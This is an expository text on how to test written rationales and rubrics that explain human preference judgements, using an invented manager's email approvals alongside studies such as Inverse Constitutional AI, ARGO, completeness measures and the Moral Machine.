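The manager's yes is weak evidence for a rationale if she would probably say yes even if the rationale were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would agree with A 90% of the time if it were her reason and 75% of the time if it were not, since most managers like to think they value courtesy. Her yes then favours A by 0.90 to 0.75, or 1.2 to 1. If the developer had thought A as likely true as false, he should now put it at about 55%. A no would be stronger evidence, at 2.5 to 1 against A, because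 she would say it 10% of the time if A were true and 25% of the time if it were false. But she might deny a rationale that reflects badly on her, such as "she approves whatever comes in just before lunch", whether or not it was true, so her no to that would be weak evidence.

Asking the manager whether she agrees with a rationale is also useful because it shows which reason she is willing to stand by. Suppose she learns that brevity predicts her approvals and objects that a long, careful reply should go out if the customer needs one. She may be wrong about her past verdicts, but she is still telling the developer how she wants future drafts handled. She is responsible for those emails, and a system that copied her habits against her stated wishes would be hard to defend to her. Whether her stated reason should override one that better predicts her approvals is a separate question about values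 and mistakes.

Her commitment also needs checking, because the people in the park were willing to stand by opinions opposite to those they had expressed minutes earlier. It is more convincing if she repeats it a week later, after seeing some of the drafts that would be stopped under it and some that would be sent.

The developer can therefore use her answers to find rationales he hadn't thought of, correct factual mistakes in the ones he has, and learn which policy she wants to adopt. He shouldn't use them to claim that A caused her past approvals, or count her agreement as a successful prediction. When he asks, he should show her A and B together and include a draft for which they imply different verdicts, so that she can't agree with both.

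## Testing a rationale on held-out judgements

In the invented example, the developer has 100 of the manager's verdicts that were not used to write rationales A, B or C. He can apply each rationale to the drafts behind those verdicts and count how often the verdict it implies matches hers. The meaning of the result depends on how he divided the verdicts, which reader applied the rationale, and how well he could have predicted her verdicts without one.

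### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Divide the verdicts before anyone writes a rationale, and keep the held-out part away from whoever or whatever will write it.
2. Write the rationales from the first part and settle their wording.
3. Fix the reader. For a language model, this means choosing the version, writing its instructions and deciding what it should do when the rationale doesn't cover a case.
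4. Give the reader each held-out case with the rationale, but without the person's verdict or anything that would reveal it, such as a note that the draft was sent. If the cases are pairs, run each one in both orders.
5. Compare the implied verdicts with the recorded ones, and report the share that match and the number of cases.

The first rule is easy to break by accident. If a developer reads all 200 drafts to decide how many principles to ask for, the held-out verdicts have already influenced the rationale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a careful way to avoid this. The researchers asked 87 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, where one answer used stored personal information and the other did not. A language model proposed criteria to explain the choices, and a statistical model learned how much weight to give each criterion. The researchers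 divided the people into five groups and tested each group using criteria and weights derived only from the other four.

Statisticians call this five-fold cross-validation. It makes good use of scarce data because every choice is used once as a test case. However, the language model writes a new list of criteria for each group, so the resulting accuracy measures the method rather than any one list. To test rationale A itself, a developer needs verdicts that A was never fitted to.

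The method used to apply a list of principles affects how far its score falls on new cases. Clifford and colleagues built their lists by adding at each step the principle that most improved a majority vote's match with the training verdicts. Averaged over three datasets and six sets of models, the vote matched 69.5% of the training verdicts but only 60.7% of the held-out ones. A language model given the same lists matched 66.4% of the training verdicts and 64.5% of the held-out ones. A developer who saw only the training figures would have chosen the majority vote, even though it did worse on new cases. The language model may have held up better because it can ignore a poor principle and use its own idea of a good answer, in which case its score is not due to the principles alone.

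### What a score has to beat

The easiest baseline always predicts the majority verdict from the first part of the data. If the invented manager approved nine drafts in ten, the baseline would score 90%, and a rationale that matched 85% of her verdicts would be less accurate than the baseline.

A harder baseline is the same reader without the rationale, since a language model can often predict a verdict without help. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, always choosing the answer written without personal information matched 55.0% of 291 clear preferences. GPT-5.2 matched 58.1% without the extracted criteria and 59.6% with them, a gain of about four pairs. The statistical model, which used learned weights and exact counts of features such as headings, matched 72.8%. The criteria were therefore useful for predicting the choices, but a reader given only their wording gained very little.

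The developer should also try an irrelevant rationale, because adding any list of rules to a prompt may change how a model judges. Henneking and Beger (2025) did this in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, using rules such as preferring cats to dogs. One of their tests used 500 held-out pairs from a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. The reader matched 56.6% of these choices with the irrelevant rules and 60.65% with principles extracted from similar pairs. The extracted principles therefore improved agreement by about four percentage points, whereas a comparison with random guessing would have suggested a gain of nearly eleven. On a set of artificial pairs, the irrelevant rules scored 62.5%. The researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to choose a harmful answer whatever the rules said.

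Finally, testing the rationale with a second reader shows how much the score depends on the first. Findeis and colleagues had several models apply principles that GPT-4o had written to explain reversed human preferences. With one list, GPT-4o matched 70.0% of the held-out verdicts, while Claude 3 Opus matched 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku 59.7%. The list helped all three, which had scored below 40% without it. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, using a set of similar lists, averaged only 39.5%, which is worse than guessing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at following rules that go against their training. Even so, a developer who reported only GPT-4o's score would have overestimated how well the principles work for other readers.

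### The invented manager's results

Suppose the developer runs the test on his 100 held-out drafts, again with invented numbers. Always predicting approval gives the right verdict on 60 drafts. Rationale A, the apology rule, is right on 78, and rationale B, the length rule, is right on 77. Rationale C, which is A with 20 exceptions, is right on 70, although it matched all 100 verdicts used to write it.

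A's score would have been slightly different on another 100 drafts. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, where p is the score and n is the number of cases:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.78 × 0.22/100) ≈ 0.041

The standard error is 4.1 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors either side of the score runs from 70% to 86%, so A is clearly better than always predicting approval. A was right on 80 of the first 100 drafts, so its score has hardly fallen, which is what we would expect from a rule with a single clause.

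C has lost 30 points. Suppose its exceptions apply to 14 of the held-out drafts, and A is right on 11 of these and C on the other three. This explains the whole difference between their scores. If the exceptions were as likely to help as to harm, C would do this badly only about 3% of the time. The developer has good reason to drop the exceptions as a group, although one or two may still be real policies.

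A and B are harder to compare. They imply the same verdict on 85 of the drafts, so only the other 15 can be used to tell which is better. A is right on eight of these and B on seven, which is as close to a tie as possible with an odd number of drafts. The one-point difference in their total scores is therefore no reason to prefer A.

More verdicts would help, but the developer would need many of them. Suppose A's true rate of correct predictions is two thirds on the drafts where A and B disagree. He would need about 70 such drafts to have an 80% chance of detecting that A predicts better than B at the usual 5% significance level. Since the two rationales disagree on 15 of every 100 drafts, he would have to collect more than 450 held-out judgements. He could reach 70 much faster by writing drafts on which A and B disagree and asking the manager to judge them.

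He should also look at which mistakes each rationale makes. If A mostly predicts approval for drafts the manager would have stopped, while B mostly predicts rejection for drafts she would have approved, B is safer to use even though it scores a point lower. A system using B would waste some of her time, but one using A would send customers emails she didn't want sent.

### The best score any rationale could reach

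If the manager sometimes gives the same draft different verdicts, no rationale can be expected to match all of them. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach given this inconsistency. The developer can estimate it by asking her to judge some drafts a second time.

Suppose that she has a usual verdict on every draft, which she gives with probability c, and that c is the same for all drafts. Suppose also that her second verdict doesn't depend on her first. The best possible predictor always gives her usual verdict, so it is right with probability c. Her two verdicts on a draft agree if both are her usual one or if neither is. The probability r that she repeats a verdict is therefore:

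r = c² + (1 − c)²

Solving for c gives:

c = (1 + √(2r − 1))/2

If the invented manager repeats her verdict 82% of the time, the square root is √0.64, or 0.8, so c is 0.9 and the ceiling is 90%. A's score of 78% is 18 points above the majority baseline, out of a possible 30.

The ceiling is higher than the repeat rate because noise can affect either of her two verdicts, while a predictor has to match only one. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days. Where they had originally said that one answer was much better, they preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time. The paper describes the model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching this repeat rate, but the formula gives a ceiling of about 85%, which would leave more room for improvement. The 85% is a rough estimate because it rests on only 46 comparisons, and because participants could also answer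 "about the same" the second time, which the formula doesn't allow for.

The assumption of equal noise is also doubtful, since people are less consistent when a decision is close. Participants who first said one answer was slightly better preferred it again only 58.6% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports that qualified human evaluators were inconsistent, particularly on a harder set of comparisons.

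The ceiling is lower when the invented manager's verdicts are noisier on some drafts than on others. In an extreme case, she always gives the same verdict on 64% of drafts and tosses a coin for the rest. She would repeat herself on all of the 64% and half of the other 36%, which again makes 82%. The best predictor would also be right on only 82%, because nobody can predict a coin toss. If her two verdicts on a draft are independent, the ceiling lies between the repeat rate and the figure from the formula, which here are 82% and 90%. A could therefore be as little as four points below the best possible score.

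If she remembers her first verdict, the second won't be independent of it, which would make her look more consistent than she is and raise the estimated ceiling. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed annotators the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals on a five-point scale. She judges one email at a time, so the developer has no order to reverse, but he can wait a few weeks and mix the old drafts with new ones.

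Averages over many people can be very stable even when any single choice is hard to predict, so the stability of an average should not be used as a ceiling on performance. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each. The reliability was about 0.97, but the paper warns that this isn't a ceiling on human performance.

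### Splitting by time, person or topic

A random split is the easiest test to pass because it puts similar cases on both sides, such as drafts to the same difficult customer. The developer can prevent this by keeping all the drafts to each customer on the same side. Other splits are harder, and the right one depends on how he plans to use the rationale.

If he wants to predict next month's verdicts, he should write the rationale from older drafts and test it on newer ones. A poor score could mean that the rationale was overfitted or that the manager's standards have changed. To tell these apart, he can also hold out some of the older verdicts. If the rationale predicts those well but the newer ones badly, it probably described her standards correctly at the time. Splitting by time could also help distinguish A from B if a new drafting system has since broken the link between brevity and apology.

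If he wants to use one rationale for several managers, he needs to test it on managers whose verdicts the rationale's writer never saw. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* divided its data this way, so its 72.8% is a score on new people. He should count managers as well as verdicts. A hundred verdicts from five managers are weaker evidence about managers in general than the standard error for 100 independent cases suggests, because each manager's verdicts reflect her habits.

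Splitting the judgements by topic tests whether the rationale extends to new kinds of case. The developer might write the rationale from billing complaints and test it on late deliveries. A rule about refunds may not cover a lost parcel, and he would find this out before the system had to handle one.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis and colleagues' Inverse Constitutional AI is one of the clearest examples of a held-out test for written principles. The name refers to constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, or constitution, and a model uses it to judge outputs. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for a list that would reproduce them. It has five steps:

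1. A language model looks at one pair at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and proposes principles to explain the choice.
2. A second model turns each principle into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the training pairs and says which answer it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
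5. The program discards principles that don't help to recover the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people had each judged. Findeis and colleagues wrote the principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. They then repeated the test with every label reversed. A larger version of the reversed test used 324 pairs for each part. They also wrote principles for individual users and for groups of people born in particular regions, but had too few verdicts to hold any out. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the reader:

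| Verdicts | Held out? | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences, 65 pairs | Yes | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Reversed preferences, 65 pairs | Yes | 66.4% | 26.9% |
| Reversed preferences, 324 pairs | Yes | 61.5% | 33.8% |
| First user, 12 pairs | No | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| Second user, 9 pairs | No | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| First regional group, 30 pairs | No | 77.2% | 58.3% |
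| Second regional group, 80 pairs | No | 61.5% | 57.1% |

On ordinary preferences, GPT-4o scored about four points lower with the principles than without them, a difference of roughly three pairs. The researchers expected little or no gain, since the model's training had already taught it what most people like. The instructions may also have lowered its score, because they required it to choose at random when no principle applied, even if it had a good idea which answer people would prefer.

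The reversed preferences are better evidence that the principles can contain information about the verdicts. GPT-4o disagreed with most of these verdicts on its own, but it matched about two thirds of the unseen ones when given the principles. However, GPT-4o may have learned little more from the principles than to pick the worse answer. When the researchers reversed the choices GPT-4o made without the principles, the reversed choices matched 72.3% of the verdicts, more than GPT-4o matched with the principles. A preference for bad answers is also much easier to spot than a manager's particular tastes.

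The experiment also shows that the method depends on testing its principles. When the researchers skipped the last two steps and chose principles at random from the groups, the score on reversed preferences fell from 66.4% to 40.8%. This was worse than guessing, even though the model had written all the principles to explain real labels.

For users and groups, the method was scored on the same verdicts it used to write the principles, so the results measure how consistent the principles are with those verdicts. For the two users, the principles improved on GPT-4o alone by about one verdict out of 12 and half a verdict out of nine, averaged over six runs. Each user's principles did worse on the other user's verdicts, which suggests that they reflect some difference between the two sets, but doesn't show that they would predict either user's next choice.

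To find out why people in the first group favoured a model called Mistral-7b, the researchers used only pairs that Mistral-7b had won. This is a further problem with the group results, because any principle that describes the model's style would fit those pairs, whether or not people chose its answers for their style. The method found that the group seemed to prefer concise answers, which is a reasonable hypothesis to test on other pairs, including ones in which Mistral-7b lost or gave the longer answer.

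Two later papers tried to improve the principles. Henneking and Beger noticed that many were too specific to one pair, such as a rule to favour the answer that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked the model for more general principles and kept the most typical one in each group instead of a random one. In a second version, they also had the model write principles from three similar pairs at a time. On pairs with a large difference in quality ratings, held-out accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.8% with the first version and 76.2% with the second. But on the harmlessness data, which they had not filtered for large differences, the original method scored 60.65% and the new versions 60.55% and 60.75%. The two answers in those pairs often differ only slightly, so the improvements may not help much with the close decisions people face.

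Using only training data, Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles early and had a model rewrite middling ones after seeing where they succeeded and failed. Held-out accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6% for the majority vote, but only from 64.5% to 65.5% for the language model reading the whole list. Agreement between the two methods rose from 73% to 78% of cases, probably because the clearer principles left less for the language model to fill in.

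### Rubrics fitted to a reward model

A held-out score also depends on whose verdicts were held out. In their work on reward models at OpenAI, Sodhi and colleagues used a method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) to find a written rubric that makes a language model judge as the reward model does. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, each of them gives a probability that y₁ is better. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average difference between these probabilities:

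min over rubrics of E[KL(P_reward model(y₁ > y₂ | x), P_judge(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric))]

E is the average over the training pairs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the reward model gives y₁ a 90% chance of being better, the divergence is about 0.37 when the judge gives it 50%, and 1.76 when the judge gives it 10%. A confident disagreement therefore counts more against the rubric than an uncertain one.

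In each round of the search, a model writes candidate rubrics, a fixed judge applies them to the training pairs, and the program scores each rubric by how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the rubric-writing model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones. Before the next round, the program adds notes on what worked and what didn't to the prompt.

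On data from ordinary chat users, rubrics reached about 76% held-out accuracy when trained on the reward model's labels and about 64% when trained on the users' labels. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths over noise in people's choices, which makes its labels easier to learn from.

The 76% measures agreement with the reward model on held-out pairs, not agreement with people. The rubrics trained on raw user labels reached 64% accuracy, but the researchers don't say which labels they used to measure this. If they scored each set of rubrics against the kind of label it was trained on, the gap may only mean that a reward model is more predictable than a person. If they scored both sets against the reward model, the rubrics trained on its labels had an obvious advantage.

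A developer who wants to predict people's judgements has to score the rubric against people's held-out verdicts, even if he trained it on a reward model's. Suppose a rubric agrees with a reward model on 76% of pairs, and the reward model agrees with users on 70%. If the rubric's disagreements with the reward model are unrelated to the reward model's disagreements with users, the rubric agrees with users on only about 60% of pairs. Depending on how the two sets of disagreements overlap, the figure could be from 46% to 94%.

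ARGO's rubrics also became simpler during training on preferences from a second group, experts on OpenAI's policies. Early versions had caps and overriding rules that the judge could easily misapply. Later ones dropped most of these and left the judge to decide how to combine the criteria, and accuracy improved. The more a rubric leaves to the judge, the more of the score may come from the judge, so the control without a rubric is especially important here. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how well the same judge, given no rubric, matched the reward model.

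### Rubrics written for each question

General criteria can do no better than chance at predicting which of two good answers people will prefer. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected expert preferences between pairs of long AI-written research reports. They kept only the two best reports for each question, and at least three experts compared each pair. A set of general rubrics written by people picked the experts' preferred report 48.8% of the time. Those rubrics came from earlier work, so nobody had fitted them to these experts' choices. It is also not surprising that criteria meant for any report don't separate two reports that have both passed a quality check.

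The researchers therefore trained models to write a new rubric for each question. The model is given the question but neither report, so unlike the systems that check rubrics for label recovery, it can't tailor the rubric to the winner. It writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria. A judge model then scores each report on every criterion, and the report with the higher weighted average wins.

Writing a rubric for each question helped little by itself. GPT-5 picked the preferred report about 60% of the time without a rubric, and rubrics written by GPT-5 scored 60.8%. Training on the experts' choices gave the best results, and a rubric's record of predicting those choices was a better guide to them than its apparent quality. Rubrics from a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 58.5% before training. Rewarding the model for rubrics that another language model rated as well designed raised this to 61.5%,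 while rewarding it for rubrics that picked the experts' preferred report raised it to 64.8%. Combining the two rewards gave 65.7%.

The model hadn't seen the test questions in training, but it had seen other questions on every topic they covered, so these scores don't show how the method would perform on a new subject. As with Liu and colleagues' rubrics, the scores measure the model that does the writing, not any one general rationale.

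Lv and colleagues compare the rubrics' 65.7% with the rate at which two experts agreed, 71.4%, which they call a practical upper bound. They conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous cases. But the test labels are majority votes of at least three experts, and a majority is easier to predict than one person. If the experts were split in the same proportion on every pair, an agreement rate of 71.4% would mean that each expert chose the more popular report about 83% of the time. A majority of three would then choose it about 92% of the time, so the upper bound would be about 92%. It would be as low as 71.4% only if the experts always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on all the others. The rubrics' score may be close to the upper bound or more than 25 points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

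## Whether a written rationale adds anything to a black-box predictor

The developer in the invented example could predict the manager's verdicts without any rationale. He could train a black-box predictor on the same 100 drafts that the language model used to write rationale A, and use its predictions to choose which replies to send. Suppose it predicts her verdict correctly on 84 of the 100 held-out drafts, while A, the apology rule, does so on 78. He can read A, which is an advantage, but he may wonder whether he can learn anything from it about her verdicts that he couldn't get from the black box.

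### What to compare

He might want to know whether A predicts as well as the black box, whether the two together predict better than the black box alone, or whether A predicts better than the black box when verdicts are scarce or the complaints are of a new kind. A rationale can pass one of these tests and fail another, so he has to run them separately.

To test whether A matches the black box, he scores both on the same held-out drafts and looks at the ones where they differ. Suppose they imply different verdicts on 14 drafts, and the black box is right on ten of these and A on four. That difference accounts for the whole six-point gap, but it is weak evidence that the black box is better, because two equally good predictors would split 14 disagreements at least this unevenly about 18% of the time.

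This is a different question from how often A agrees with the black box, which OpenAI's ARGO measures for its rubrics. A and the black box agree on 86 drafts, but both are wrong on 12 of them.

To find out whether A improves the black box, he needs a nested comparison, in which one model is a special case of the other:

log-odds of approval = a + b·s(x) + c·R(x)

Here s(x) is the black box's score for draft x, and R(x) is 1 if the rationale implies approval and 0 if it implies rejection. Setting c to zero gives the black box alone. He estimates a, b and c on drafts that neither the black box nor the writer of A has used, then compares the two versions on further drafts. If he estimated them on the black box's own training drafts, its scores would look more accurate than they are, and A would get too little weight.

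Accuracy can stay the same even when adding A improves the predictions. Suppose the black box gives a group of drafts a 70% chance of approval, and she does approve 70% of them. A implies approval for 60% of the group, of which she approves 80%, and rejection for the rest, of which she approves 55%. Approval is still the best guess for every draft, so adding A doesn't change the number of correct verdicts. But a system that sends only drafts with at least a 75% chance of approval could now send those for which A implies approval and hold back the rest. Log loss, the average of −log(the probability given to her verdict), reflects this improvement, falling from 0.61 to 0.58 for the group.

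The reader works out A's verdict from the draft, which the black box also has. If the black box already gave the true probability of approval for every draft, A's verdict could not improve its predictions. A gain in the nested comparison therefore means that the black box had too few verdicts to learn from or made poor use of them, unless the reader had information that the black box lacked. So rationales should help most when data are scarce.

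### How much of the achievable improvement a rationale delivers

A gap of six points means more if the best possible score is 85% than if it is 100%. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. The completeness of a theory is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that it delivers:

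completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an expected error on new cases. In the invented example, always predicting approval is wrong 40% of the time. If we take the higher of the earlier estimates, the noise ceiling is 90%, so the best possible predictor is wrong 10% of the time. A is wrong 22% of the time, so its completeness is (40 − 22)/(40 − 10), or 60%. The black box is wrong 16% of the time, so its completeness is 80%.

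Estimating the best possible error is the hard part. Fudenberg and colleagues chose experiments in which many people had answered the same questions, so that they could use a lookup table that predicts the average or most common answer to each question in the training data. With enough answers per question, no other predictor with the same information can do much better.

One of their datasets contains 8,906 answers from 179 Swiss students, who stated the certain payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. The naive baseline predicted each lottery's average payout. Expected utility theory, in which the value people place on money follows a curve and they weigh outcomes by their probabilities, was only 11% complete. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people can also overweight or underweight probabilities, was 95% complete. Its error was still large, at 67.4 compared with 103.8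 for the baseline, but the lookup table's error was almost as large, at 65.6. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement among the students, which no theory could predict from the lottery alone.

The researchers also asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips and tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Two published theories of how people misjudge randomness were 10% and 14% complete. A table that used only the number of heads so far reached 59%, so the theories left out a simple pattern.

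If a theory is nearly complete, another theory using the same information won't predict much better, so the researcher needs new information, such as who is answering. If it is far from complete, a better theory could still improve predictions using the information she already has.

Completeness also depends on which cases are tested. A theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where one move was clearly best against an opponent who chose at random. A's 60% would likewise apply only to the manager's current mix of complaints.

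The developer can't build a lookup table, because no two drafts are alike. His repeat test put the ceiling between 82% and 90%. The black box helps narrow this range, since the ceiling can't be lower than the true accuracy of any predictor. If the black box's true accuracy is 84%, the ceiling is between 84% and 90%, and A is between 60% and 75% complete. But the 84% has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the lower end of the ceiling's range is still uncertain.

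### Whether the theory would have fitted anything

Prospect theory's 95% looks less impressive if the theory could have fitted almost any set of answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measured this by generating answers that nobody gave. They drew 100 random patterns of lottery values, subject to common-sense rules such as never valuing a lottery less because its prizes are larger. Then they fitted the theory to each pattern f and calculated how much of the naive baseline's error was left:

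δ(f) = d(theory, f) / d(naive baseline, f)

Here d is the distance between the predictions and the pattern, with the theory's parameters set to fit the pattern as closely as possible. The restrictiveness of the theory is the average of δ(f) over the random patterns. A value near 1 means the theory fits hardly any of the patterns better than the baseline, and a value near 0 means it fits nearly all of them. Completeness is 1 minus the same ratio, computed on real data.

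| Theory | Predicts | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, three parameters | Lottery values | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, probability weighting only | Lottery values | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Expected utility | Lottery values | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Moves in games | 0.436 | 0.915 |
| Noisy reply to a random opponent | Moves in games | 0.727 | 0.930 |
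| Cognitive hierarchy with noise | Moves in games | 0.729 | 0.822 |

Prospect theory removed 71% of the baseline's error on randomly generated answers. It did better on the real answers, so it captures something about people, but much of its success comes from flexibility. It is this flexible with only three parameters, so a low parameter count doesn't show that a model is inflexible.

In the games, an appealing psychological theory added almost nothing to the predictions. This theory, the cognitive hierarchy, assumes that players differ in how many steps of "she thinks that I think" they work through. A simpler theory assumes that everyone responds as if the opponent moves at random, and makes more mistakes when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. Adding the steps of reasoning to the simpler theory raised its completeness by only 0.002 and made it much less restrictive.

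A developer could apply the same idea to a procedure for writing rationales. Suppose he shuffles the manager's first 100 verdicts many times, which breaks any link between the drafts and her approvals, and has the language model look for the best one-clause rule each time. Always predicting approval is wrong on 40 verdicts in every shuffle. If the best one-clause rule is wrong on 36 on average, the procedure's restrictiveness is 36/40, or 0.9. On her real verdicts, rationale A is wrong on only 20, which gives a ratio of 20/40, or 0.5, so A fits far better than a one-clause rule would by luck. The procedure that produced rationale C would fit any shuffled set perfectly, so its restrictiveness is 0.

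### How close readable features come to a reward model

Movva and colleagues, who found that annotators marked down talk of sustainability, also measured how much of a reward model's success readable features could reproduce. Their method has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each of the two responses in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. The researchers subtract one list from the other.
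2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that must reconstruct each list from a few features. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. To name a feature, they show GPT-5 five pairs on which the feature has a large value and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with other pairs to get five candidate descriptions.
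4. A smaller model applies each description to 300 other pairs and marks which response fits it better. The correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values is the description's fidelity. The researchers keep the best description and set the feature aside if the correlation isn't statistically significant.
5. A logistic regression predicts the annotators' choices from the features.

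The annotators' choices enter only at the last step, so GPT-5 can't tailor a description to the verdict.

The researchers compared the features with a reward model that they had trained on the same choices. They used a measure called AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which the first response won than to one in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column of the table shows how much of the reward model's improvement over guessing the features achieved:

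| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for about four active features per pair. But the shares vary too much for a developer to assume a similar figure for their own data. The features did worst on HH-RLHF, a collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. One likely reason is that the features describe only the responses, while the best response often depends on the question. When the researchers added the interaction between question and response to a predictor based on the full embeddings, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which still left most of the gap. They had also removed questions with objectively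 correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where these features would probably do worse.

The shares measure completeness relative to one three-billion-parameter reward model, not to the noise ceiling. An eight-billion-parameter model was about as accurate on Community Alignment (68.7% against 68.6%), but a much stronger predictor might widen the gap.

A more serious limitation is that the regression used the features' numerical values, not their descriptions. The descriptions' fidelity averaged 0.33 across all 32 features, including those the researchers later set aside. A description such as "emphasises sustainability" therefore captures only part of what its feature measures, and a reader who had only the descriptions might predict much less well. One could test this by having a model mark every pair using the descriptions alone, then fitting the regression to those marks.

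Movva and colleagues ran a kind of nested comparison against Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model for principles directly. They took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets and put both sets into one regression. Of their own 50 features, 34 still made a statistically significant contribution, as did 21 of the 50 from the other method, so each set contained predictive information that the other lacked. The researchers did not report adding either set to the reward model, so we don't know whether the readable features would have improved it.

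### Using the black box to find what a rationale misses

Even a black box that predicts better than a rationale can be used to improve it. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, describe a method that compares a simple theory with a strong predictor instead of with people's recorded choices. They call it scientific regret minimisation because it concentrates on errors that the theory could have avoided. In outline:

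1. Train a black-box predictor on a large set of human decisions.
2. Fit a simple, readable theory to the same decisions.
3. List the cases on which their predictions differ most.
4. Look for something these cases have in common and add it to the theory.
5. Refit the theory and repeat until it predicts about as well as the black box.
6. Test the new parts of the theory on new people.

The usual approach would be to list the cases on which the theory differs most from the recorded decisions. The trouble is that accidents produce many of the biggest differences. Let f(x) be the true pattern, g(x) the theory's prediction, and y a recorded decision, which equals f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². The theory's average squared error against the record is:

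E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is what the researcher wants to find, and the second is noise. As the number of different cases grows, so does the chance of extreme accidents, and these rise to the top of the list. If she compares the theory with the black box's prediction f̂(x) instead, she gets:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²]

The noise has gone, but the black box's own errors have taken its place. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the black box is the better guide when these do less damage than the noise did:

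E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²] < σ²

Suppose the invented manager gives her usual verdict on a draft 90% of the time. The variance of a single verdict is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the black box's probabilities are typically off by 0.2, and its errors are unrelated to A's, the left side is 0.2², or 0.04. The developer would then do better to compare A with the black box than with her individual verdicts.

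The condition that the errors are unrelated matters more than the inequality suggests. If the black box had learned nothing beyond the theory, so that f̂ equals g plus a little random error, the left side of the inequality would be small or negative and the inequality would hold easily. Yet the list of disagreements would be useless, because a mistake that both share never appears on it. In practice, the researchers instead waited until the black box predicted better than the theory. This rules out the extreme case, but the two can still share some mistakes.

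### The Moral Machine study

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. They used about 15 million decisions in which the car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory assigned a value to each type of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and added penalties for swerving and for saving people who were crossing illegally. It had 22 parameters, while the black box, a neural network, had more than 3,000.

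The theory differed most from the recorded decisions on a dilemma with four humans on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. In the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans, while the theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In each of the 44 similar dilemmas the researchers found, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. The researchers treat the odd result as noise. With 649 answers it can't be ordinary chance, so it is more likely a fault in the data, but in either case revising the theory to fit it would have made the theory worse.

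The biggest differences between the theory and the network were more informative. They came from dilemmas in which humans were crossing illegally in front of the car and animals were crossing legally in the other lane. Most people chose to swerve and hit the animals. The theory often predicted the opposite, because its two penalties together outweighed the extra value it gave to a human. The researchers therefore added a principle that people save humans over animals regardless of who is crossing legally. The next group of errors suggested a preference for the young over the old. The researchers added six such contrasts in the first round and more specific combinations in three further rounds.

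The theory's accuracy on held-out dilemmas rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. The best achievable accuracy was about 80.4%, although this is probably a little high because the researchers calculated it from the same decisions it was meant to predict. The theory's completeness, meaning its share of the possible improvement over guessing, rose from 84% to 88%. Four rounds of work added only a little to the theory's predictive power, most of which was there at the start.

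The better argument for the method is that it led to discoveries that held up in new experiments. The researchers recruited 2,086 people online and preregistered three sets of predictions, recording them before collecting the data. The first was that people save criminals less readily than other humans when the alternative is a dog. This was true in all 18 comparisons, by 11 to 28 percentage points.

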